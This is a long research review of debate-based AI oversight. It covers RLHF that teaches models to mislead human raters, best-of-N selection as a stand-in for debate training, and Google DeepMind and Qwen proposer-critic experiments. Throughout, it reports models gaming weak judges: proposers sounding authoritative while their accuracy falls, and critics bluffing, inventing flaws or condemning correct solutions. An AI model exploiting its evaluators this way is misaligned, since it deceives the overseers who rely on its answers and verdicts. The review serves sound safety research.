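Consultancy is a worst case of human feedback, because the consultant cannot choose its answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose its own answers to *QuALITY* questions and argue for them, using a reward model in place of human raters. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question, with the passage in view, to decide whether the model was right. Training made people approve the model's answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, but barely changed how often the model was correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. A model trained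 to write programs showed a similar pattern.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later cast doubt on what caused this. It found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could gain reward mainly by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation.

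Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers have to shorten texts, and said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it, as debate studies do. But the debate studies gave their judges verified quotations to make up for the missing story, and this reward model had none. The human results still show that training can produce a model that misleads people without anyone intending it, but they are weak evidence that well-built human feedback would do so. Kenton and colleagues provided better evidence of the general problem in 2026. They trained a model on an AI judge's approval alone, using mathematics problems that both the model and the judge could see in full, and the model's accuracy eventually fell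 while its reward kept rising.

### Better verdicts without much refutation

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because debaters can refute lies. Arnesen and colleagues found that accuracy rose, as this predicts, but found little evidence that refutation caused the rise. Debaters who could reply to each other helped the judge only slightly more than consultants who could not, and the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates.

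In one of their transcripts, the debaters argue about why a family is travelling together. One says they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and quotes a character called Reba on having many children. The other says they want to make money, and quotes Grampa about his hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each debater begins by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, in almost the same sentence. The second debater then quotes Grampa complaining about the quality of some "'23 models," and presents this as evidence of a commercial motive. Both replies sound like rebuttals, but the judge learns little from the accusation because both sides make it.

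Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters may have been unable to refute each other properly, or that the judge may have ignored refutations it could have used, but their experiment cannot show which. The first explanation seems plausible for a model with eight billion parameters, and would mean that refutation might start to matter with more capable debaters. The second would be more worrying, because better refutations would not help a judge that ignores them.

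Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add almost nothing, but their critic had read the proposer's answer before writing its first message, so that message already responded to a specific claim. Only the second round of mutual accusations looks dispensable, not the critic's first objection.

If debaters improve verdicts mainly by finding better quotations, the gains may stop once they quote the best evidence available. Refutation should also work for reasoning that no quotation can settle. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only reading comprehension, and that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments.

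The weak evidence for refutation also matters for safety. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate people. He answered that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation and on judges to enforce rules of good-faith argument. In the experiment he had just described, training against an opponent seemed to discourage empty assertions, but there was little evidence that the judge used one debater's objections to the other.

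Michael also noted that more accurate verdicts do not yet mean more accurate answers from the model. A model that answers freely may produce two wrong answers, and he said researchers had done little work on how to choose between them in a way that moves the model toward correct ones.

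## Best-of-N search as a test of debate training

Training debaters is expensive, and when a run fails, the cause may be the debate rules or the training settings. Selecting the best of several arguments from a model is easier to control. If selection has the same effects as training, researchers can use it to test debate rules first and train only with the promising ones. Whether they can rely on this depends on how strongly selection favours high-scoring arguments, and on what training can do that selection can't.

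### How strongly selection favours the top answers

Suppose a model writes a pool of $N$ answers and a judge's scores rank them from 1, the lowest, to $N$, the highest. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers from the pool at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The winner has rank $r$ or lower only if every draw does, which happens with probability $(r/N)^n$. Subtracting the probability that the winner ranks below $r$ gives

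$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of five with $n=2$, the top answer wins with probability $1-(4/5)^2$, or 0.36.

| Rank | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| 1 (lowest) | 0.20 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |

One pool is therefore enough to calculate the effect of every $n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for models that give some answers more often than others.

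The accuracy of the selected answer is the sum of the probabilities of selecting each correct answer. Suppose only the answers ranked 3 and 4 are correct, so the judge's favorite is wrong. Accuracy is 40% with no selection, 48% with $n=2$ and 11% with $n=10$, even though the judge's average score for the selected answer rises with $n$. A judge that improves accuracy under mild selection can therefore reduce it under strong selection.

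### Distance from the original model

Researchers often measure optimization pressure by how far it moves a model from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer $y$, take the logarithm of the new probability $q(y)$ divided by the original probability $p(y)$, then average over the answers that the new model gives:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

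With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$, the standard bound is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

At $n=16$, the largest number of drafts in Khan and colleagues' human trials, this is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.84 nats.

The formula comes from labelling each answer with $u$, the fraction of the model's possible answers that it outranks. Selection makes an answer $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this factor is $\log n+(n-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ over the selected answers is $-1/n$.

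Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the distance can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, because selection can at most make the better answer certain, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. In the pool of five with $n=2$, the actual distance is 0.180 nats and the bound is 0.193. The two nearly agree when a model is very unlikely to write the same answer twice in $n$ attempts, which should be true of 100-word arguments.

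The KL divergence from the original model grows slowly with the number of samples. A thousand samples give at most 5.9 nats and 60,000 give about 10, so best-of-N needs a lot of compute long before it moves the model very far.

### The dispute over the proxy

When Khan and colleagues posted their results on LessWrong, one reader was surprised that nobody had trained the debaters. The reader had taken "more persuasive" to mean that the researchers used the judge's gradient, which shows how to change a debater's output to sway the judge most, and thought the results would generalize much less without it. Someone replied that best-of-N is a really good approximation of reinforcement learning (RL). Valentine, a co-author of the paper, thought it was only a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL training," and that real training would apply much more pressure and spread the ratings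 more widely.

There was already some evidence on this from outside debate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a substitute for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized answers against a smaller model, and checked how the large one scored the results. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the large model's score:

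$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both, the score rises and then falls as the answers increasingly exploit the smaller model's errors. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much farther, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. A model can change in many ways that don't affect its reward but still add to this distance. They therefore advised against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, so the 1.84 nats of best-of-16 can't be converted into a number of training steps.

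Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the large model's score against the smaller one's. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak, but the curves had similar shapes. This similarity is probably the best argument for using best-of-N as a proxy for training. If it also holds for debate, best-of-N can show whether accuracy rises or falls as a debater wins more often, even though training would raise the win rate further.

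There is also a theoretical argument. If reinforcement learning maximizes reward with a penalty on KL divergence, its ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues on the conditions under which best-of-N becomes equivalent to this solution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, then tested both best-of-N and this kind of direct reweighting. In both cases, the true score grew roughly as

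$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Best-of-N therefore seems to behave like other idealized ways of favouring high-reward answers. But neither method updates a model's weights, and Gao and colleagues found that actual reinforcement learning strays from the ideal.

### Behaviour that selection cannot find

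Best-of-N selection is unlikely to find behaviour that the original model almost never produces. If a misleading trick appears in one of every 100,000 arguments, a set of 16 drafts has a 0.016% chance of containing it. Training can teach the trick gradually, by first reinforcing more common arguments that resemble it.

The number of samples needed to match training depends heavily on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared best-of-N sampling with training for models that write code to draw pictures. It estimated that matching the gains from 1,000 training steps would take about a million samples, based on extending fitted lines well beyond the data. It cites an earlier estimate of only 100 to 1,000 samples for mathematics. Nobody has published a comparable figure for debate.

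The omission matters most for judge exploitation. In the same discussion, Valentine expected that human debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try many strange adversarial strategies, and he would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy. Sixteen drafts from a model that argues normally are unlikely to include such a strategy, so a good result with best-of-N is weak evidence that a judge would resist a debater trained to find one.

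### Sampling a debate as a tree

Khan and colleagues ranked each draft against a placeholder instead of a real reply, and their debaters defended fixed answers. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, matched debate training more closely by using proposer-critic debate and measuring proposer accuracy. They consider success in this test necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work.

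For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. These form a tree in which every path is a complete debate. The judge reads each debate and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution is correct. The judge's score is the probability it gives to "yes," divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no."

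The researchers then choose the critic's strength $m$ and the proposer's strength $n$, and work from the inside of the tree outwards. In an invented example, the tree has two solutions with two critiques each, and the percentages are the judge's scores for the solution.

| Solution | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Value with $m=1$ | Value with $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 70% | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
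| B (wrong) | 90% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

1. With $m=1$, the critic picks a critique at random, so a solution's value is the plain average of its two scores.
2. With $m=2$, the critic draws twice and keeps the critique that lowers the score more. It ends up with the more damaging critique three-quarters of the time, so A's value is $0.75\times60\%+0.25\times70\%=62.5\%$ and B's is $0.75\times50\%+0.25\times90\%=60\%$.
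3. The proposer now ranks the solutions by value. With $n=2$, it picks the higher one three-quarters of the time.

When the critic is unoptimized, B has the higher value and proposer accuracy is 25%. Optimizing the critic gives A the higher value and raises proposer accuracy to 75%, because the critic now uses a devastating critique of B more often. A rebuttal round adds another selection within the first step, where the proposer favours the reply that most restores the judge's score.

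The debater in the main experiments was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning turned off to save money. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. Gould and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges.

They used 28 questions drawn from LiveCodeBench's competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles, and miniF2F's theorems, which were to be proved in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. To leave room for improvement, they chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts.

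A full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater and costs roughly \$500 per question, plus \$3 for judging. Running 28 questions costs about \$14,000 for each debater. Every extra turn multiplies the number of calls, so longer debates quickly become unaffordable.

### What the judge, critic and rebuttal contribute

Gould and colleagues first used best-of-N selection for the proposer against the judge, with no critic. On the grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell. The judge's errors were therefore large enough for selection to exploit, even though no model had been trained against the judge.

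Adding a critic fixed this on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. The proposer won less often, and more of its selected solutions were correct. The critic was instructed not to concede, so it could not help the judge by agreeing with correct solutions, as the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could. Its objections must have hurt wrong solutions more than correct ones.

On all three tasks, making the critic stronger had no detectable effect on proposer accuracy, which was about the same whether the critic used a random critique or the best of ten. The pattern held when Gould and colleagues averaged over the three judges.

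Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer's win rate rose. On the Lean proofs, the judge has to predict whether a proof will pass the checker without running it. A rebuttal can claim that a theorem exists in Lean's library or that a step completes the proof, and a weak judge may be unable to check either claim. This may explain why the proposer became both more persuasive and less accurate. Rebuttals made little difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but the answers there were already fixed. When answers are strongly selected instead, a small bias toward certain wrong answers can be magnified.

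Longer debates use more computing, which might have explained the gains. Gould and colleagues therefore let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate before writing its solution. The extra thinking improved accuracy on every task, but it helped less than debate on the programming problems and grid puzzles and more on the Lean proofs.

They also repeated the experiment with 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always. The general trends were the same, with a larger gain from rebuttals on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, letting the judge reason before its verdict improved accuracy when there was no critic but made little difference when there was one. The weak judge apparently benefited more from a stronger model's critique than from its own extra reasoning.

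### Why the critic result is inconclusive

A stronger critic had no detectable benefit. There may be none, but small benefits are hard to detect with this method. When the proposer selects only weakly among its solutions, even a perfect ranking of them can raise accuracy only a little, and a weakly optimized critic can hardly change the ranking. Stronger selection could have larger effects, but it also makes the measurements noisier because the results depend on fewer samples.

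Under the rank formula, with 50 critiques and $m=10$, the five most damaging critiques receive $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the total weight. The weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of ten critiques instead of 50. The same happens to the proposer's solutions when $n=10$. One unusually good or bad critique or solution among the top few can change the result for the whole question.

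There were also only ten programming problems, so if accuracy on one problem goes from 0% to 100%, the average rises by ten points. To estimate the uncertainty, Gould and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, then the solutions to each question, then the critiques of each solution. When the debate included rebuttals and the proposer selected strongly, a better critic seemed to help on the programming problems, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

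The results also varied by question. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because they were better at finding an input that made a wrong program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critique did not include such an input, and optimizing the critic reduced accuracy.

One of the five successes is less reassuring because the strong critique reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation. The task was to write a program that calculates the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$ from one example. A weak critique tried $N=2$ and $M=1$, calculated 6, and said that the formula matched. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique calculated 4 for the same input and said that the formula's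 answer of 6 was wrong, and the judge's score fell to zero. The correct value is 5.

The correct number is 5. The network is a line of three points, so the first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge accepted it. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but it does show that selection can reward a confident claim to have found a counterexample, which would be harmful if the program were correct.

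A follow-up comment on the study separated two ways that extra critiques can help. Averaging over many ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution holds up, while selecting the most damaging critique makes the opponent stronger. Averaging had a large effect, but selection had very little except on programming problems with rebuttals. In the main results, the unoptimized critic's value already averages over a pool of 50 critiques, so the gains from adding a critic do not show that one critique per solution would be enough.

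### How far the proxy can stand in for training

One objection to this test is that sampling a group of solutions and favouring the best resembles a single step of reinforcement learning, whereas training takes many steps. Gould and colleagues reply that selection acts directly on the outputs, while a training step changes them only slightly, through the model's weights. In their experiments, selection often raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, and it was sometimes strong enough to lower accuracy.

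This reply is convincing for the proposer playing against the judge alone, because the experiment produced the failure that researchers worry about in training. It is less convincing for the critic, because the proposer had not clearly started to exploit debates with an unoptimized critic, though accuracy was beginning to bend downward in some cases. A stronger critic may become useful only after the proposer has learned to beat the unoptimized one. Gould and colleagues suggest testing this with harder questions or much more selection.

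Best-of-N also treats each question separately, whereas training on one question changes how the debater argues the next. If a phrase sways the judge on every question, training would reinforce it each time. Radhakrishnan's debater learned such an opening in 2023. Best-of-N may select such a phrase on one question, but this does not make the phrase more common on the next.

The experiment also differs from a realistic training run in some ways. The critic could not reason privately before speaking, so it often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. A critic that could think first might benefit more from optimization. The main judge had to answer in one word because the method needs finely graded scores. If a judge gave only five yes-or-no votes, many solutions would tie at five out of five and the method could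 not rank them.

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs match the proxy's result that a critic can protect a weak judge from exploitation by a proposer. But until the researchers imposed a word limit, their critics learned to win almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Selecting among ten short critiques had given little sign of this failure. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them is only a rough check on the proxy. Gould and colleagues plan to compare their measure with full training runs.

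## Reinforcement learning with a proposer and a critic

In 2026, two projects each used reinforcement learning, which best-of-N search only approximates, to train a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In both projects, training with debate produced more accurate answers than training without a critic. The judge's verdicts got much worse in one project but stayed about as good in the other.

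### The training loop

One model plays both roles, under different prompts. Kenton and colleagues, who published the larger of the two experiments at Google DeepMind in August 2026, trained theirs as follows:

1. As the proposer, the model reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As the critic, the same model reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
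3. The judge reads all of this except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, its reward $r$ is 0.75 and the critic's reward, $1-r$, is 0.25.
4. The training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Responses from both roles update the same weights, but the judge stays frozen.

To work out which turn was responsible for the result, the researchers pick one turn at random, keep the earlier turns fixed and sample several responses at that point. If they pick the critique, every version of the debate has the same solution. So if the proposer scores 0.75 after one critique and 0.25 after another, the difference comes from the critiques or from noise in the votes.

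The researchers use the true answers only to measure proposer and judge accuracy, not in this training. After training, they keep only the proposer's first response and discard the critic. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues say they therefore mostly don't mind what the critic does, even if it lies, as long as the proposer's solutions improve. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues a case as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

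Both projects compared debate with two other kinds of training. One was open consultancy, in which the judge scored the solution without a critic. In the other, a program checked each final answer against an answer key, which shows roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect judge.

### Better answers from a worse judge

The smaller project trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. It used the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Some debates ended after the critique. In others, the proposer replied and the critic responded once more. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about \$250.

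Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate finished between consultancy and training on true answers, as the researchers had predicted. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, all the methods gave similar results. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge's accuracy in the longer debates dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found a mistake. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

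The proposer could keep improving because the algorithm compares solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its improvement depends on how much better correct solutions score than wrong ones. In this invented example, the proposer is right 75% of the time.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct solutions | 90% | 30% |
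| Judge accepts wrong solutions | 70% | 10% |
| Average advantage of a correct solution | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 45% |

Late in training, the judge is wrong more often than it is right, but it still favours correct solutions over incorrect ones by as much as before. Gould and colleagues of Arcadia Alignment likewise point out that the judge's signal in their best-of-N search only has to be informative on average. But if the critic wins every debate, all solutions score zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

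The results came from a single random seed. The researchers say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They did not include an untrained critic for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether training the critic helped.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems came from a private collection and were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own.

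The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $a$ be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $b$ the wrong ones it accepts, $c$ the correct ones it rejects and $d$ the wrong ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1. The three hypothetical judges below each see 100 solutions, 75 of which are correct.

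| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| After the proposer learns to exploit it | 75 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 80% | 0.40 |
| After the critic learns to exploit it | 30 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 55% | 0.38 |

When the proposer exploits the judge, accuracy barely changes because most solutions are correct anyway, but MCC drops by almost a third. MCC also drops when the critic exploits the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore use a falling MCC as their measure of judge exploitation. A drop doesn't prove exploitation, though, since a better proposer may leave only subtle mistakes, which the judge could miss without being misled.

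Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily. Proposer accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off at its peak.

| Training | Runs | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

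Training on true answers beat training without a critic by 4.7 percentage points, and debate beat it by 2.1. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx45\%$$

The 45% figure is rough. Given the published intervals, debate's lead could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.5 points. If debate's true peak were 73.7% and the other two figures were exact, the share would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues say their intervals are too narrow because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from only one run.

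They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Researchers need the true answers to find a peak, so on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer also took longer to reach its peak. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would show how much of the delay in exploitation was due to the critic. The transcripts suggest that the critic mattered, because late in debate training the proposer still lacked the habits it developed when it trained alone.

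Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, but the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with reasoning.

### What the proposer and critic learned

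With no critic, the proposer learned to sound authoritative, take unjustified shortcuts and add text that endorsed its own answer. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the proposer's steps.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, in numerical order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first. Since any of the first seven letters might still be on the pile, the proposer counted $2^7=128$ orders.

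But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are done. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can be missing or take any of $k+1$ places, so the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

The solution included no justification for its assumption about letter 9, but repeatedly described the answer as clear and correct. The judge restated the assumption as a fact and accepted 128.

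In debate, the critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, which won a few votes but seldom a majority.

A debate from later in training shows a useful critique. The problem has three positive numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, with

$$E=\frac{x}{y}+\frac{y}{z}+\frac{z}{x},\qquad F=\frac{y}{x}+\frac{z}{y}+\frac{x}{z},\qquad E+F=8$$

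The task is to find the smallest possible value of $EF$. The proposer showed that $E$ must be at least about 3.62, assumed that it could equal this bound, and got a minimum of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no positive numbers give that value of $E$, because a cubic equation in the proposer's solution would then have one real root instead of three. The critic was right, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge, which could test the objection on an equation it already had, rejected the answer.

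The critic's instructions made little difference by the end of training. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later. The two prompts led to the same behaviour because both used the reward $1-r$.

### Why critics came to dominate

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues set no length limit on critiques. Critiques grew much longer, critics won almost every debate, and proposer accuracy fell sharply. The immediate cause was the judge's preference for long arguments, but the rules also favour the critic. The critic sees the solution before writing and can tailor its critique to it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will hold up against any critique.

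The reward also encourages critics to mislead the judge. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, a critic that wins only when the solution is wrong can win at most 25% of its debates. To win more, it has to convince the judge that correct solutions are wrong. As the proposer improves, more of the critic's possible reward depends on misleading the judge.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly at all three limits. At 150 words critics became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but proposer accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

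A word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake, and the judge may then accept a wrong answer. A critic can usually explain one bad step in a contest problem within 100 words, but might need more for a flaw in a large program. Choosing a suitable limit would also be harder on a task without an answer key. A critic that won nearly every debate would be easy to spot from the rewards alone, but milder exploitation would not.

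### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the judge's ability matters by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debate. MCC and proposer accuracy held up worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also reply to the critique.

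With that extra reply, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no reply. MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply did not help because the judge's verdicts were already stable.

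The debates themselves were less encouraging, because critics facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed, often making false claims about what the solution contained, and proposers answered with accusations of their own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a reply. It had less time to think but could still follow an argument. This may be why debate helped it, while the smallest judges in earlier experiments gained nothing.

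### Training against instructions to mislead

The researchers also told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Following the instruction earned no reward, and solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than hiding a mistake. As in the main experiment, the judge stayed more reliable when there was a critic.

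With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict. The critic invented flaws throughout training, and the judge often believed it. The proposer still became about as accurate as in debates with ordinary prompts, so answers again improved even though verdicts got worse.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. A model can learn to ignore a sentence in its prompt fairly easily, but it might keep deceptive behaviour from earlier training. The result also depends on the judge still preferring correct solutions on average, since otherwise the model would gain nothing by ignoring the instruction.

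### When the players stop improving

A steady win rate in self-play can mean that neither player is learning or that both are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, the researchers ran cross-play matches, pairing each player with opponents from checkpoints 5% earlier and 5% later in the run. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%.

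Proposer accuracy also levelled off at around 40%, which fits the cross-play results. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling, in which players keep returning to abandoned tactics. But matches between such close checkpoints might not reveal slow progress or a long cycle. A round robin between all checkpoints, like the one Arnesen and colleagues ran, would be a stricter test.

Since critics stopped improving early, the researchers checked whether the model had reached the limit of its ability to find mistakes. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. In one version, the critic gave its own verdict on each solution and earned a reward for being right, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the right verdict after reading its argument, and it improved only slowly.

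The model could evidently learn to recognise wrong solutions but struggled to convince the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this result suggests that this advantage may not be enough. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may tend to stick with its initial judgement. The task is also harder than ordinary criticism because the critic has to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones.

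### Opposite trends in judge quality

The Qwen critics made their judge worse, while the Gemini critics left theirs about as good as before. Kenton and colleagues say a key difference between the projects is that Qwen3-30B had little left to learn. It could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, and they suspect this is why the Qwen team limited its responses to 768 tokens. On harder problems, a model can earn more reward by learning to solve them and to find real mistakes.

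This could have affected the judge through the critic's reward. When most solutions are already correct, a critic can gain much more reward by attacking correct work than by finding mistakes.

The Qwen team mainly blamed its debate rules, under which critics received no reward for honesty and always spoke last. These rules probably contributed, but they cannot explain the difference between the projects, because the main Gemini debates had both too.

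Critique length may explain more. A limit of 768 tokens allows perhaps 500 words, several times what the Gemini critics could write. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, their critics also came to dominate, and the results were worse than in the Qwen experiment because proposer accuracy collapsed.

The strength of the judge probably also matters. Llama 3.1 8B deteriorated faster than the Qwen judge, and the weakened Gemini judge lost MCC during debate training, which the normal one withstood. So the two sets of results may not conflict, since a short critique shown to a fairly capable judge seems much safer than a long one shown to a weak judge. But the projects differed in their models, problems, critique lengths and training methods. Repeating the Qwen experiment with 100-word critiques would help separate these explanations.

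### Does the critic need training?

Gould and colleagues found that, in best-of-N search, a well-prompted critic with no optimization improved proposer accuracy about as much as an optimized one. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, call it essential to train the critic together with the proposer, because frozen critics in their preliminary training runs did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse.

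A frozen critic cannot learn to exploit the judge, so developers could perhaps do without tight word limits. Freezing the critic would also let them use the whole batch to train the proposer.

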